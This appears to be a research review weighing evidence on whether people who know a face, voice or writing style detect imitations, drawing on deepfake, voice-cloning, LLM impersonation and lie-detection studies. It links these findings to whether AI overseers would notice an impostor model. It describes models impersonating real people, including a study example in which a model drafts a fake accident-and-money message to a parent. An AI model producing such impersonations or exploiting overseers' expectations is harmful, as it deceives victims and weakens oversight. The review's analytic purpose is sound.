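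Familiarity helped a little in this task. Detection of the fake rose from an estimated 22% at the lowest familiarity to 31% at the highest, so even people who knew the celebrity very well missed it more than two times in three, with two genuine photographs next to it. The paper's figures for sets of three real photographs conflict. It reports almost no effect of familiarity on the odds of a correct answer, but also a predicted rise from 44% to 55%.

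These were still images, and video may be different. Kramer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nas and de Kleijn in which familiarity did help people detect deepfake videos. They suggest that a video gives viewers more to check, such as whether the sound matches the lips. A listener on a phone call can't make that check.

Results for faces may not hold for voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same people on both and found no evidence that those good at detecting synthetic faces were also good at detecting synthetic voices.

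### Familiar voices

The experiments on familiar voices are smaller and disagree with one another. In the most encouraging result, people told artificial voices from real ones about 80% of the time when they knew the voice and about 50% when they didn't. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, attribute these figures to a survey of 200 people by Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*.

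The familiar voices in that survey belonged to famous people, and the software is now old. Wenger and colleagues also tested synthetic speech on Microsoft's speaker-recognition service, which accepted only 30% of the better program's clones for one set of speakers and 22% for another, even though the researchers had up to two minutes of clean audio of each target. Listeners may easily reject a poor copy of a voice they know, but the first premise of the argument about overseers concerns good imitations.

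López-Jareño and colleagues tested the same idea with newer clones and found almost no benefit from knowing the voice. They took interview clips of ten Spanish celebrities, including singers, athletes and journalists, and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from one or two minutes of audio. They made at least three versions of each clone and kept the best. 28 native Spanish speakers judged clips of about ten seconds as natural or artificial, and said whether they knew the celebrity's voice. They were right 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

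People who knew a voice and people who didn't judged the same clips, which is an important strength of the design. But 28 listeners and 20 clips are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from familiarity. The averages also combine real and artificial clips, which could hide the pattern that Kramer and colleagues found. In their second experiment, the average of the two percentages rose from about 47% to 54% with familiarity, even though viewers caught fewer fakes. A small rise in overall accuracy for familiar voices could likewise come entirely from listeners recognising real clips more often.

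Another experiment suggests that knowing a voice makes clones of it harder to detect. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, describes preliminary findings from 120 listeners in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Listeners correctly identified 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump's voice and about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a technology presenter with a much smaller following.

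McVean suggests that familiarity may make people worse at detection, but the comparison can't establish this because the two men had different voices and different clones, and Trump's clone may have been better. To isolate familiarity, a researcher would need to play the same clone to people who know the voice and people who don't, and it would be hard to find listeners who have never heard Trump. The article also doesn't report how often listeners mistook real clips for fakes, so readers can't calculate d' or c.

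McVean's most useful evidence is a comment from one listener, who thought the speaker sounded like an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump. The listener was judging by character, which a scammer can copy by writing suitable words. The same reasoning could lead someone to believe a caller who says what Daniel would say in trouble.

### The cloned professor

Only one of these detection experiments tested people who knew the speaker personally. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) cloned the voice of a professor at their university in Offenburg, Germany, from about three hours of his lectures. They asked 102 people to judge ten real recordings of him and eleven fakes.

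Barnekow and colleagues found that participants recognised the clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. That is the average for everybody who took part, and about a third of them didn't know his voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure but describes the professor as familiar to the participants. Barnekow and colleagues also give the results by group.

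| Listeners | Number | Fakes detected | All clips judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% | 67% |
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 55% | 57% |
| Colleagues and other faculty members | 17 | 27% | 38% |
| Others, about two-thirds of whom didn't know his voice | 52 | 27% | 33% |

Students who knew the professor detected more than twice as many fakes as the group made up mostly of strangers, so the study is better evidence that familiarity helps than that it doesn't. But his colleagues, who presumably also knew his voice, detected no more fakes than the group of mostly strangers.

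The groups also differed in other ways. The students were between 18 and 31 and worked with computers, while the colleagues were between 29 and 64. Barnekow and colleagues suggest that the students had better hearing, took the task more seriously and may have replayed clips despite being asked to listen only once. Some listeners said they had judged by noise and echo, which the researchers had added to the real recordings so that sound quality wouldn't reveal which clips were real. A listener who judged this way could do well or badly without knowing the professor.

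The scoring makes the percentages hard to compare with other experiments. Listeners could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea". The researchers left out the "no idea" answers and gave half weight to the two hesitant ones. If a hesitant correct answer earned half a point, a listener who got everything right but never felt sure would have scored 50%. A result of 37% therefore doesn't mean people did worse than chance.

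*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and concluded that familiarity with the person in a deepfake improves detection. It cites two studies for this, the experiment with the professor and one by Thaw and colleagues that tested 20 people on videos. Another paper cites the experiment with the professor as an example of people failing to recognise a familiar voice. The experiment's groups are too small and too different from one another to settle whether familiarity helps.

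In Gohsen and colleagues' own experiment, 30 participants listened to about 15 seconds of each of four newsreaders, then judged whether clips of them were real or cloned. They correctly identified 70% of the real clips and 63% of the clones, close to what Barrington and colleagues found with listeners who hadn't heard the speakers before. Some participants said they had compared a clip with the voice they remembered, but we can't infer from 15 seconds of listening how well people would judge a voice they have known for years.

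### Friends and relatives

One experiment has used clones of friends' voices, though participants didn't have to detect them. Rosi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other. Then 47 of these people and 47 strangers rated recordings and clones for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. Friends rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, on every trait except dominance. Friends also rated a clone higher the more it sounded like the person they knew.

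This suggests that friends hear something in a clone that strangers don't. Rosi and colleagues point out that cloning software tends to smooth away peculiarities of accent and style, which friends may miss even if strangers prefer the smoother voice. But a listener can find a voice slightly less trustworthy without concluding that a machine produced it. Someone might notice that a friend sounds flat and assume the friend is tired. To measure detection, an experiment would have to ask friends directly whether they were hearing a clone and record how often they were right.

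As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether parents, grandparents or partners can tell a good clone of their relative from a real recording. McVean plans to test family and friends, and López-Jareño and colleagues recommend similar work because of its relevance to phone scams. For now, any estimate of how well relatives would do has to rely on evidence about celebrities and one professor, and on the ratings of 47 people.

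Experiments with celebrities could overstate how easily a clone would fool a relative. People know an actor from films and publicity pictures, often with make-up, a script and good lighting, and have never talked with him. They know their partner's voice far better, and some have recognised it from half a second of "um". A relative may also be harder to clone, because a celebrity has left hours of clean recordings, while a scammer may find only a few noisy clips of a student on social media. Wenger and colleagues found that even a little noise in the source recordings ruined the clones they made in 2021, although newer software may cope better.

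There are also reasons to think that relatives would do worse on a real call than the experiments suggest. Nearly everyone in these experiments knew that some of the items were fake, and in most of them about half were. A mother who picks up the phone has no such warning. People have seen fake videos of politicians and actors and may be on guard for more, but few have ever received a fake call from their own child. Experiments also let people give the task their full attention. (Gohsen and colleagues found that watching a screen for certain digits while listening barely lowered accuracy, from 68% to 66%, but that is a mild distraction compared with news of an accident.)

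A relative's confidence can't make up for the missing experiments. Gary Schildhorn had no doubt that he was hearing his son, but the evidence is mixed on whether confident listeners are more likely to be right. López-Jareño and colleagues found that more confident listeners were more often right, at least in Spanish, their own language, and Gohsen and colleagues found the same with newsreaders. But Ivory and colleagues found that confidence predicted accuracy for faces and not for voices. None of the three studies tested listeners on the voice of someone they loved.

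The first premise, that people often accept a good imitation of someone they know well, can be true even if familiarity helps. If strangers accepted 70% of clones and relatives accepted 35%, relatives would do much better but still often be wrong. The premise is well supported for celebrity faces, since the viewers most familiar with the celebrities accepted about seven fakes in ten. Support is moderate for celebrity voices, where listeners in the Spanish experiment missed 29% of the interview clones and those who heard clones of Trump missed 37%. For close relatives, the evidence comes from the scam cases, which show that such mistakes happen but not how often, and from the students who knew the professor and still missed a good share of the fakes of him.

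The conclusion about overseers, that familiarity protects people only a little, is harder to support than the premise because it requires comparing how people who know the source and people who don't respond to the same imitation. Kramer and colleagues did this with faces and found a small gain in sensitivity but no gain in catching fakes. López-Jareño and colleagues did it with voices, but with too few listeners to be sure of the answer. Nobody seems to have done it with a good clone of someone the listener knows personally.

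## How expectation takes the place of checking

According to the second premise, people accept an imitation because it matches what they expect of someone they know. Daniel's grandmother knows not only his voice but also what he usually talks about and when he tends to ring, so a call that fits these habits could persuade her that she is talking to Daniel before she has listened closely to the voice. One of McVean's listeners judged a clip in a similar way, deciding that it must be genuine because of a low opinion of Donald Trump. But one person's remark can't show how much the content of speech matters. To measure that, researchers have to keep the imitator the same and change what he says.

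### The Carl Bildt experiments

Researchers in Sweden tested listeners with imitations of Carl Bildt, the country's prime minister in the early 1990s. In 1997, Schlichting and Sullivan found that a good imitation of Bildt giving a political speech misled many listeners, possibly because they expected a politician to talk about politics. *Who knows Carl Bildt?* (Zetterholm, Sullivan and colleagues, 2003) pooled the Swedish listeners from several follow-up experiments, which all followed the same steps, and compared those who knew Bildt's voice with those who didn't.

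1. The listener heard a professional imitator speaking as Bildt. Some heard him give a political speech, and others heard him explain how to bake a cake. The researchers told them that they would have to recognise the voice later.
2. The listener then heard a voice line-up of 54 clips, in which six men read parts of the political speech. The six were Bildt himself, the imitator in his natural voice and four others. Each man supplied three extracts, and the listener heard each extract three times.
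3. After each clip, the listener answered "yes" if it was the voice from the first step and "no" if it wasn't.
4. At the end, the listener reported whether they were familiar with Bildt's voice.

The correct answer was the imitator's natural voice, and a "yes" to Bildt meant that the imitation had worked. Zetterholm and colleagues calculated d' with Bildt as the target, so H was the share of Bildt's clips that got a "yes" and F was the share of all other clips that did. A high d' here means that the imitator did well, whereas in the detection experiments it meant that the listener did.

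| Imitation heard first | Knew Bildt's voice? | Listeners | d' for Bildt | "Yes" answers that went to Bildt | "Yes" answers that went to the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Yes | 104 | 2.66 | 75% | 5% |
| Cake recipe | Yes | 99 | 1.79 | 54% | 5% |
| Political speech | No | 24 | 1.18 | 45% | 10% |
| Cake recipe | No | 22 | 0.85 | 37% | 7% |

If a listener wrongly said "yes" to 5% of the clips of the other five men, she would say "yes" to about 85% of Bildt's clips with a d' of 2.66, and to about 56% with a d' of 1.79.

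Hardly any listeners picked out the imitator. He received at most 10% of the "yes" answers in any group, less than the roughly 17% each of the six men would have received if the answers had been spread evenly.

People who knew Bildt's voice chose him much more often than people who didn't. This may be partly because the imitation matched their memory of his voice, so they thought "that's Bildt" and then listened for him in the line-up. People who had never heard him had to remember a new voice and could only choose whichever man sounded most like it. Zetterholm and colleagues suggest instead that listeners recognise a familiar voice better in a line-up, but this is less likely because the voice they heard in the first step was an imitation, not Bildt's own.

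The topic also affected listeners who knew Bildt's voice, whose d' was significantly higher after the speech than after the recipe. Among the other listeners, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Zetterholm and colleagues conclude that the topic couldn't influence people who didn't know Bildt, because they had no idea what he would normally talk about.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. The difference between speech and recipe was 0.87 for those who knew the voice and 0.33 for those who didn't, but a direct test of whether the topic mattered more to one group than the other (the interaction) was not significant. An effect of the same size can easily be significant among 203 people but not among 46. The listeners who didn't know Bildt were also younger (average ages 20 and 18, compared with 27 and 28), and 21 of the 22 of them who heard the recipe were women.

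The topic effect may also have causes other than expectation. The line-up clips came from the same political text as the imitated speech, so listeners who had heard the speech were comparing voices saying the same words. Those who had heard the recipe had to match a voice talking about cake with voices talking about politics, which is harder whatever they expect a politician to talk about. The imitation of the speech may also have been better than the improvised recipe. Either difference could have raised d' after the speech. The smaller gap among people who didn't know Bildt might be a rough measure of these other effects, but the groups are too small to rely on.

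The paper also contradicts itself about response bias. It first reports a significant difference in c between listeners who knew Bildt's voice and those who didn't, but later reports none, so we can't tell whether familiar listeners were also more inclined to say "yes" in general.

*Detection of imitated voices, who are reliable earwitnesses?* (Eriksson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) again compared two imitations of one person, only one of them on a topic that fitted him. Topic again had a significant effect on d'. Older listeners were less convinced than younger ones, particularly by the imitation on the unexpected topic. If they knew the man better, that knowledge may have helped them most when the topic didn't fit him.

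Together, these experiments moderately support the idea that what a speaker says affects who listeners think he is. Using the topic this way is usually reasonable, since a man who sounds like Bildt and talks about tax policy is more likely to be Bildt than one who talks about sponge cake. But an imitator can easily choose a topic that fits. For example, a scammer who has read on social media that Daniel is in Mexico can mention Mexico when pretending to be him.

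### Changing the speaker during a call

Listeners also have beliefs about who is speaking before they hear the next sentence. Wu and Cai (2024), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, review evidence that people interpret words using a mental model of the speaker, which they update as they listen. A sentence about not being able to sleep without a teddy bear seems natural from a little girl and odd from a man. In one experiment they describe, people who expected two speakers were slower and less accurate than people who expected one, although later work has questioned this result.

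A listener who assumes the speaker will stay the same might not notice a replacement. *When less is heard than meets the ear* (Fenn, Shintel and colleagues, 2011) tested this by secretly changing the caller during a phone conversation. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Change deafness*, a young woman rang each participant, supposedly for a study of memories of smells, and said she had twelve questions. After the third, another woman took over without announcing herself. After the interview, a "supervisor" came on the line and asked whether anything unusual had happened. She then asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the interviewer's voice had changed.

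Only one of 16 people in the first experiment and one of 24 in the second noticed the change. When a man replaced the woman in another experiment, 11 of 12 people noticed. Participants had therefore paid enough attention to the voice to notice a large change.

A memory test gives a better idea of how much participants had taken in. Before asking about a change, the supervisor played recordings of voices and asked which one belonged to the interviewer. 74% of participants chose an interviewer over a stranger, but when both voices were interviewers, they chose the first about as often as the second. Fenn and colleagues conclude that people remembered only coarse information about both voices. A roughly similar replacement could fit that memory as well as the original speaker.

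In another experiment, the researchers warned 12 people that the interviewer's voice might change, and nine of them correctly reported that it had. Some of the nine could have been guessing, but six knew exactly when it changed. So most people can hear such a change if they listen for it. In an ordinary conversation, the researchers write, people "are free to focus attention on the linguistic message".

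The participants had known the first interviewer for only three questions and had no reason to care who she was. A woman talking to her husband would probably notice if another man took over. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how people respond to a change in a voice they know well, but it suggests a correction to the second premise, which describes someone who compares a source with memory and finds a match. Most of Fenn's participants seem to have made no such comparison after the conversation began. They had taken the speaker's identity as given, and only a much larger change would have made them reconsider. If a grandmother does the same, the likeness matters most in the first few seconds of the call, when she decides that the caller is Daniel.

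### Imitating how someone writes

Overseers of AI models mostly read text, which has no pitch or accent, so they have to judge who wrote it by the wording, the content and the circumstances in which it arrived. Circumstances that match a reader's expectations can help an imitator for a long time. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, then emailed her family and friends as Debbie for almost three years. They knew her well, but they were also expecting emails from someone who was travelling. Without the emails and her relatives' recollections, we can't establish how closely he copied her style or whether anyone had doubts.

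In an early test of machine imitation, published in 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten philosophical questions. A version of the language model GPT-3 with extra training on his writings answered the same questions, and participants tried to pick out Dennett's answers. For two questions, experts on his work chose one of the model's answers more often than his own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than guessing. Some knowledge of philosophy evidently helped, but specialist knowledge of Dennett seems to have added little. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

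#### Chatting with a friend or an imitation

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant experiment on writing, recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 "hosts". Each participant had three-minute text conversations, some with a host and some with a language model imitating that host. Each conversation began with a prompt that was either general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, or personal, such as a favourite holiday. The system delayed the model's replies to match the host's typing speed. Afterwards, participants judged whether they had been talking to the host or to an AI.

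The researchers made some imitations by including a sample of the host's messages in a model's prompt, and others by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on the host's past messages. Most of the imitations also had a "memory", a store of facts and experiences drawn from those messages, which the system searched during the conversation.

| Who or what was writing | Judged to be the real person |
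|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with sample messages and memory | 5% |
| o1, with sample messages and memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with sample messages and memory | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the largest set, without memory | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the largest set, with memory | 44% |
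| The real person | 71% |

The prompted models tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic. The much smaller Llama model did better after fine-tuning, although it sometimes changed the subject abruptly. For the best imitation, H is 0.56 and F is 0.29, which gives a d' of about 0.7. Strangers who listened to cloned voices in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues had a similar d', even though the participants in this study knew the person and could ask questions. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but knowing the person didn't make the imitation easy to detect.

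How often participants texted the host and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted their accuracy, but how close they were to him did not. Shi and colleagues report that even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. A sister may have known the host all his life without knowing how he writes to people. This is evidence against the argument about overseers, because a programmer gets to know a model almost entirely by reading its output, which makes her more like a friend who texts every day than a sister who doesn't. However, the choice of model predicted accuracy better than anything about the participants.

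Content may also help make up for style, as the results suggest that knowing the right facts makes an imitator more convincing when the conversation turns to them. With memory, the best Llama model's average rating in conversations about personal subjects rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, where seven meant "definitely human". On general subjects, where personal facts were less useful, it fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.2. But the margins of error are wide, and the overall difference between 42% and 44% could easily be chance.

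Shi and colleagues also had models impersonate people to ask for money. In one example, Claude wrote a message to "mom" about a car accident, a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills. It mentioned that the parents had helped buy the car the year before. The researchers didn't try this on real parents, but a mother who read it would find a detail she expected only her child to know.

Most of the participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and they all knew they might be talking to an AI. Shi and colleagues think other people would be easier to fool. But a scammer would rarely have years of someone's private messages for fine-tuning.

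#### What newer models can do

Newer models are not necessarily good at imitating individuals from a prompt alone. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. A program converted each text into a list of numbers representing its style and calculated the distance between the imitation and the reviewer's own writing. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.26, the value that best separated the two kinds of pair.

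Most of the models struggled to meet that standard. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the sample. Authors were easier to imitate if their reviews closely resembled one another, but an unusual style made no consistent difference.

Other studies have also found that prompted imitations leave traces. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to imitate an ordinary person's style from a few samples of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a study by O'Sullivan in which GPT-4o imitated particular authors consistently, but statistical analysis could distinguish the imitations from the authors' genuine texts. These are computer measurements, however, and a program that counts small differences in word use can detect an imitation that a reader would accept.

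Fine-tuning gives much better imitations, as it did with text messages. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. Of these readers, 28 had creative-writing training and 516 were college-educated general readers. The percentages for prompted models in this table are calculated from the published odds ratios.

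| Readers | Chose the AI passage when the model had only a prompt | Chose the AI passage when the model was fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 51% | 80% |

Expertise helped readers reject a mediocre imitation. The trained writers usually preferred the human passage to the prompted one, while general readers had no preference. The experts' advantage nearly disappeared when the passages came from fine-tuned models. A leading AI-text detector also missed most of these, flagging 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

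Chakrabarty and colleagues compared imitations only with each other, so we don't know how often their readers would have mistaken a fine-tuned model's passage for Rushdie's own writing. The experiment does show that a machine can match readers' idea of an author better than a skilled human imitator can.

A reader's idea of an author's style may consist of its most noticeable features. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), an expert explains why a fine-tuned model's imitation of the novelist Junot Díaz seemed closer to the original than a human writer's. The expert finds the human version too restrained and mentions the model's parentheses, sentence fragments, and Spanish words and slang. These are some of the most noticeable features of Díaz's prose, so they are the ones a reader is most likely to look for and an imitator is most likely to copy.

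### Not noticing and explaining away

Someone who accepts an imitation may have noticed nothing wrong, or may have noticed something and found an innocent explanation for it, such as a bad phone line. More careful listening would help only in the first case.

Participants fairly clearly did not notice the change of interviewer. When the supervisor asked directly whether the voice had changed, almost nobody said it had. Participants who had heard a different voice and assumed that the interviewer had moved the phone could have mentioned it then.

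The Bildt experiments can't distinguish between two explanations. An expected topic might have drawn listeners' attention away from the voice, or listeners might have heard an odd vowel and ignored it because everything else was so typical of Bildt. The researchers recorded only "yes" and "no" answers, which either process could have produced.

There is better evidence that the same oddity can lead to different conclusions, depending on what people think is possible. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, participants took the real person for an AI in 29% of conversations. They were looking for signs of a machine, so a stiff or confusing reply from a friend could count as one. In everyday life, they would probably have assumed the friend was tired or busy. People also tend to judge messages honest more often than not (truth bias), which makes an innocent explanation more likely to come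 to mind first.

None of these experiments tested whether people explain away more oddities when they know the speaker well. Researchers could test this by playing a flawed clone of someone's voice to that person's friends and to strangers, and asking both groups to report anything odd and what they thought had caused it. If friends reported more oddities than strangers did but still accepted the clone, they would be explaining the oddities away.

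The same distinction applies to a programmer who reviews a model's code. If she skims it because it usually looks fine, she may miss an unfamiliar structure, and reading more slowly would help. But she may notice the structure and assume that the provider has updated the model or that she worded her request differently. Both happen often enough to be reasonable guesses. She would have to find out whether there had been an update, because rereading the code wouldn't tell her whether she had guessed correctly.

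## Trust and pressure as explanations

A grandmother who pays a caller posing as her grandson Daniel usually loves and trusts the real Daniel, and the caller gives her little time to think. However well or badly the caller matches her memory of Daniel, she might pay because she believes whatever Daniel tells her, or because she is too frightened to judge the voice. If trust or fear fully explained why victims pay, the second premise of the argument about overseers would be wrong.

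### Two theories of trust

In 1986, the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that closeness makes people worse at catching each other's lies. Their model is a chain:

1. As two people become closer, each grows more confident of being able to tell when the other is lying.
2. This confidence strengthens truth bias, so they judge more of what the other says to be honest.
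3. Because of this truth bias, they catch fewer lies.

Truth bias leads to missed lies mostly as a matter of arithmetic. A wife who judges nearly everything her husband says to be honest will miss nearly all his lies, even if she could detect many of them if she tried. The earlier steps in the explanation are psychological claims and could be false. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) cites Levine and McCornack's 1992 study of romantic couples, which supported them. People who were more confident that they could read their partner had a stronger truth bias and were less accurate.

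Timothy Levine, one of the researchers on that study, has since developed a broader theory that applies to strangers as well as couples. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Normally, they don't even think to doubt it. This is different from truth bias, which is the tendency to judge a message honest when they do consider whether it is.

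Levine thinks the default is useful because most people are honest most of the time and communication depends on believing them. He traces the theory to a 1990 experiment in which McCornack and Levine made some members of 107 unmarried couples suspicious of their partners. Even very suspicious participants leaned towards believing their partners, though suspicion substantially improved their accuracy under certain conditions.

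In a 2014 article, Levine listed what can end a listener's default assumption that a speaker is honest. The listener may see a motive for lying, the speaker may seem dishonest, the story may be inconsistent or conflict with something the listener knows, or a third person may warn the listener. The script of a family-emergency scam deals with several of these. The caller's tears explain an odd manner, facts from social media keep the story consistent with what the grandmother knows, and the demand for secrecy keeps her from talking to relatives who might warn her.

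### Confidence and accuracy

There is good evidence that people can feel they know someone without being able to tell when that person is lying. In *On “knowing your partner”*, Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995) had 103 students each interview a student of the opposite sex about HIV risks, such as drug use and past partners. Half of the answers were lies, and the interviewers knew that some would be. After each answer, they guessed whether it was true and estimated the chance that their guess was right.

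The interviewers were right 51.9% of the time, no better than chance, but thought they had been right 70% of the time. They recognised 70.1% of the true answers but only 33.7% of the lies. The formulas for d' and c, with "lie" in place of "synthetic", give a d' of about 0.1, meaning the interviewers could barely tell lies from truths, and a c of about 0.5, meaning they leaned clearly towards "true".

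That leaning would cause fewer errors in ordinary life, where lies are rarer. If 95 of every 100 answers were honest, the same interviewers would be right about 68% of the time. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines an earlier review of lie-detection research because the experiments so often use equal numbers of truths and lies.

Some of the interviewers had first chatted with the other student for ten minutes about subjects such as courses and hobbies. They liked the student more and felt they knew them better, with an average rating of 4.65 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.53 for those who had not chatted. But they were no more accurate and no more inclined to believe the answers. The second result doesn't fit McCornack and Parks's chain, although ten minutes of small talk doesn't make people close.

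In a second experiment, Swann and colleagues told people there was a 50–50 chance that a woman had HIV, then showed them a video of her. She did have it. Some people saw her only for a moment, while others watched her talk for a minute about her background and interests. This small amount of familiarity made people think she was less likely to be infected, even though they had just been warned.

In *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, Cash, Spenard and Russell (2024) had participants judge statements by people they already knew, people they had become familiar with only during the experiment, and strangers. Participants thought they were most accurate with people they already knew. They were more accurate with them than with strangers, but no more accurate than with the people they had become familiar with during the experiment. They also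 believed practised statements more often, whether or not the statements were true and whoever made them, which may help scammers who tell the same story to many people.

Neither experiment confirms the chain's prediction that closeness makes people worse at detecting lies. *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, a Purdue University dissertation, even reports that intimate partners were generally more accurate than friends, whether the lies were about facts or feelings.

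### New friends, five months apart

Morris and colleagues tested how lie detection changes as a friendship develops. They recruited 45 pairs of students who had become friends within the previous month. One friend in each pair watched eight film clips in front of a camera, showing their real feelings during four and the opposite during the other four. The other friend then watched recordings of the first friend's face and a stranger's, and guessed which expressions were real.

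Five months later, the pairs repeated the procedure with new films, and the judges also saw the old recordings again. This could show whether the judge or the sender had changed. A judge who had learned to read her friend should do better on both the old and new recordings. If only the sender had changed, the judge should improve only on the new ones.

| Judge and sender | First session | Old recordings, five months later | New recordings, five months later |
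|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends, judging the friend | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Close friends, judging a stranger | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Less close friends, judging the friend | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| Less close friends, judging a stranger | 48% | 50% | 55% |

Judges correctly identified 61% of their friends' expressions as real or faked, compared with 48% of strangers'. The advantage held for both real and faked expressions, so judges weren't simply believing their friends. On a nine-point scale of how genuine the expressions looked, they rated friends about 5.0 on average and strangers about 4.9. If friendship had strengthened their truth bias, they should have rated friends clearly higher.

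Close friends improved only on the new recordings, so Morris and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the senders. They don't know what the senders did differently. Judges found the senders less expressive in the second session, and the researchers suspect that the senders' expressions had become subtler and more individual, so that only a close friend could read them.

The improvement from 56% to 66% is uncertain because it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.09), although close friends improved more clearly at guessing whether the film was pleasant, from 57% to 72%. The gap between close friends' accuracy about their friends and about strangers grew from 6 to 28 percentage points, but more than half of that growth came from a drop in their accuracy about strangers, which nobody had predicted. Closeness made little difference overall. Across the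 two sets of fresh recordings, close friends were right about their friends 61% of the time and less close friends 62%.

Five more months of friendship didn't help the judges see anything new in the same recordings. If much of a grandmother's skill at reading Daniel depends on how he behaves with her, that skill may not help her much in reading a stranger who is pretending to be him. But she might notice that something she is used to from Daniel is missing. The experiment didn't include impostors, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

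Closeness may impair detection most when the truth would hurt. Friends lost their advantage when a sender hid an unpleasant feeling behind a pleasant expression. Morris and colleagues connect this with earlier work on motivated inaccuracy, the failure to notice something one would rather not know. In a 1999 study by Anderson, people judged whether their romantic partner was lying about finding someone else attractive. They did worse than strangers and were more inclined to believe their partner, particularly when the truth threatened the relationship.

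### A friend's lie and a false friend

In all of these experiments, the liar's identity is not in doubt. A woman who wonders whether her husband really liked her cooking still knows she is talking to him. Daniel's grandmother has a different problem, because a stranger could also give her a plausible account of the accident.

Trust built up between two people therefore explains only part of the scam. The caller benefits from the grandmother's trust in Daniel only after she has mistaken the caller for him. Her trust can then explain why she believes in the arrest and the gag order and sends money, but not why she made the mistake. This fits the experiment in which people chatted by text with a friend or an AI imitation, where how close people were to the friend didn't significantly predict how accurately they judged.

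Truth-default theory applies to more of the scam, because "Grandma, it's me" is also a statement. The grandmother may accept it just as she accepts the next speaker's claim to be a lawyer, although she doesn't know his voice and has no reason to be fond of him. This could help explain how scammers succeeded with their own voices before cloning was available.

But the default still requires some likeness. If the caller had the voice of a seventy-year-old man, she would probably be suspicious at once. On this view, the match matters mainly because a large mismatch would make her stop and think, as most people did in the experiment with the changing interviewer when a man replaced a woman.

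### Urgency, fear and secrecy

Pressure could affect a victim in several ways. Fear might use up the attention she needs to hear a flaw in the voice, which would lower her sensitivity, and a poor line makes flaws harder still to hear. Pressure might also change her response bias. She may accept the caller on weaker evidence than usual because, if she hangs up on the real Daniel, he could spend the night in a cell. Or she may judge the voice as she normally would but feel unable to hang up and check.

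Deborah Del Mastro's case suggests that pressure can delay checking considerably. The sobbing voice may have played a part at the start, but the caller's threats better explain why she took five hours to ring her daughter.

The only experiment close to such a call is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which researchers staged phone scams with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from a number they trusted. The researchers then looked for common themes in the participants' accounts of the experience.

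They found the combination of voice and number very effective at getting people to do what the caller asked. Both the people who received the calls and those who lent their voices thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency. This is direct evidence that a cloned voice of a relative or friend can convince someone on an actual call, which experiments with celebrities can't provide.

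Seven people are far too few to estimate how often it would work. Even if all seven had complied, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 100%. The design also combines the voice with the trusted number, so it can't show how much either contributed, and a false number can be effective without a familiar voice. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports ten phone-phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who didn't know they were taking part. Falsifying the caller ID significantly helped trick people into revealing their Social Security numbers.

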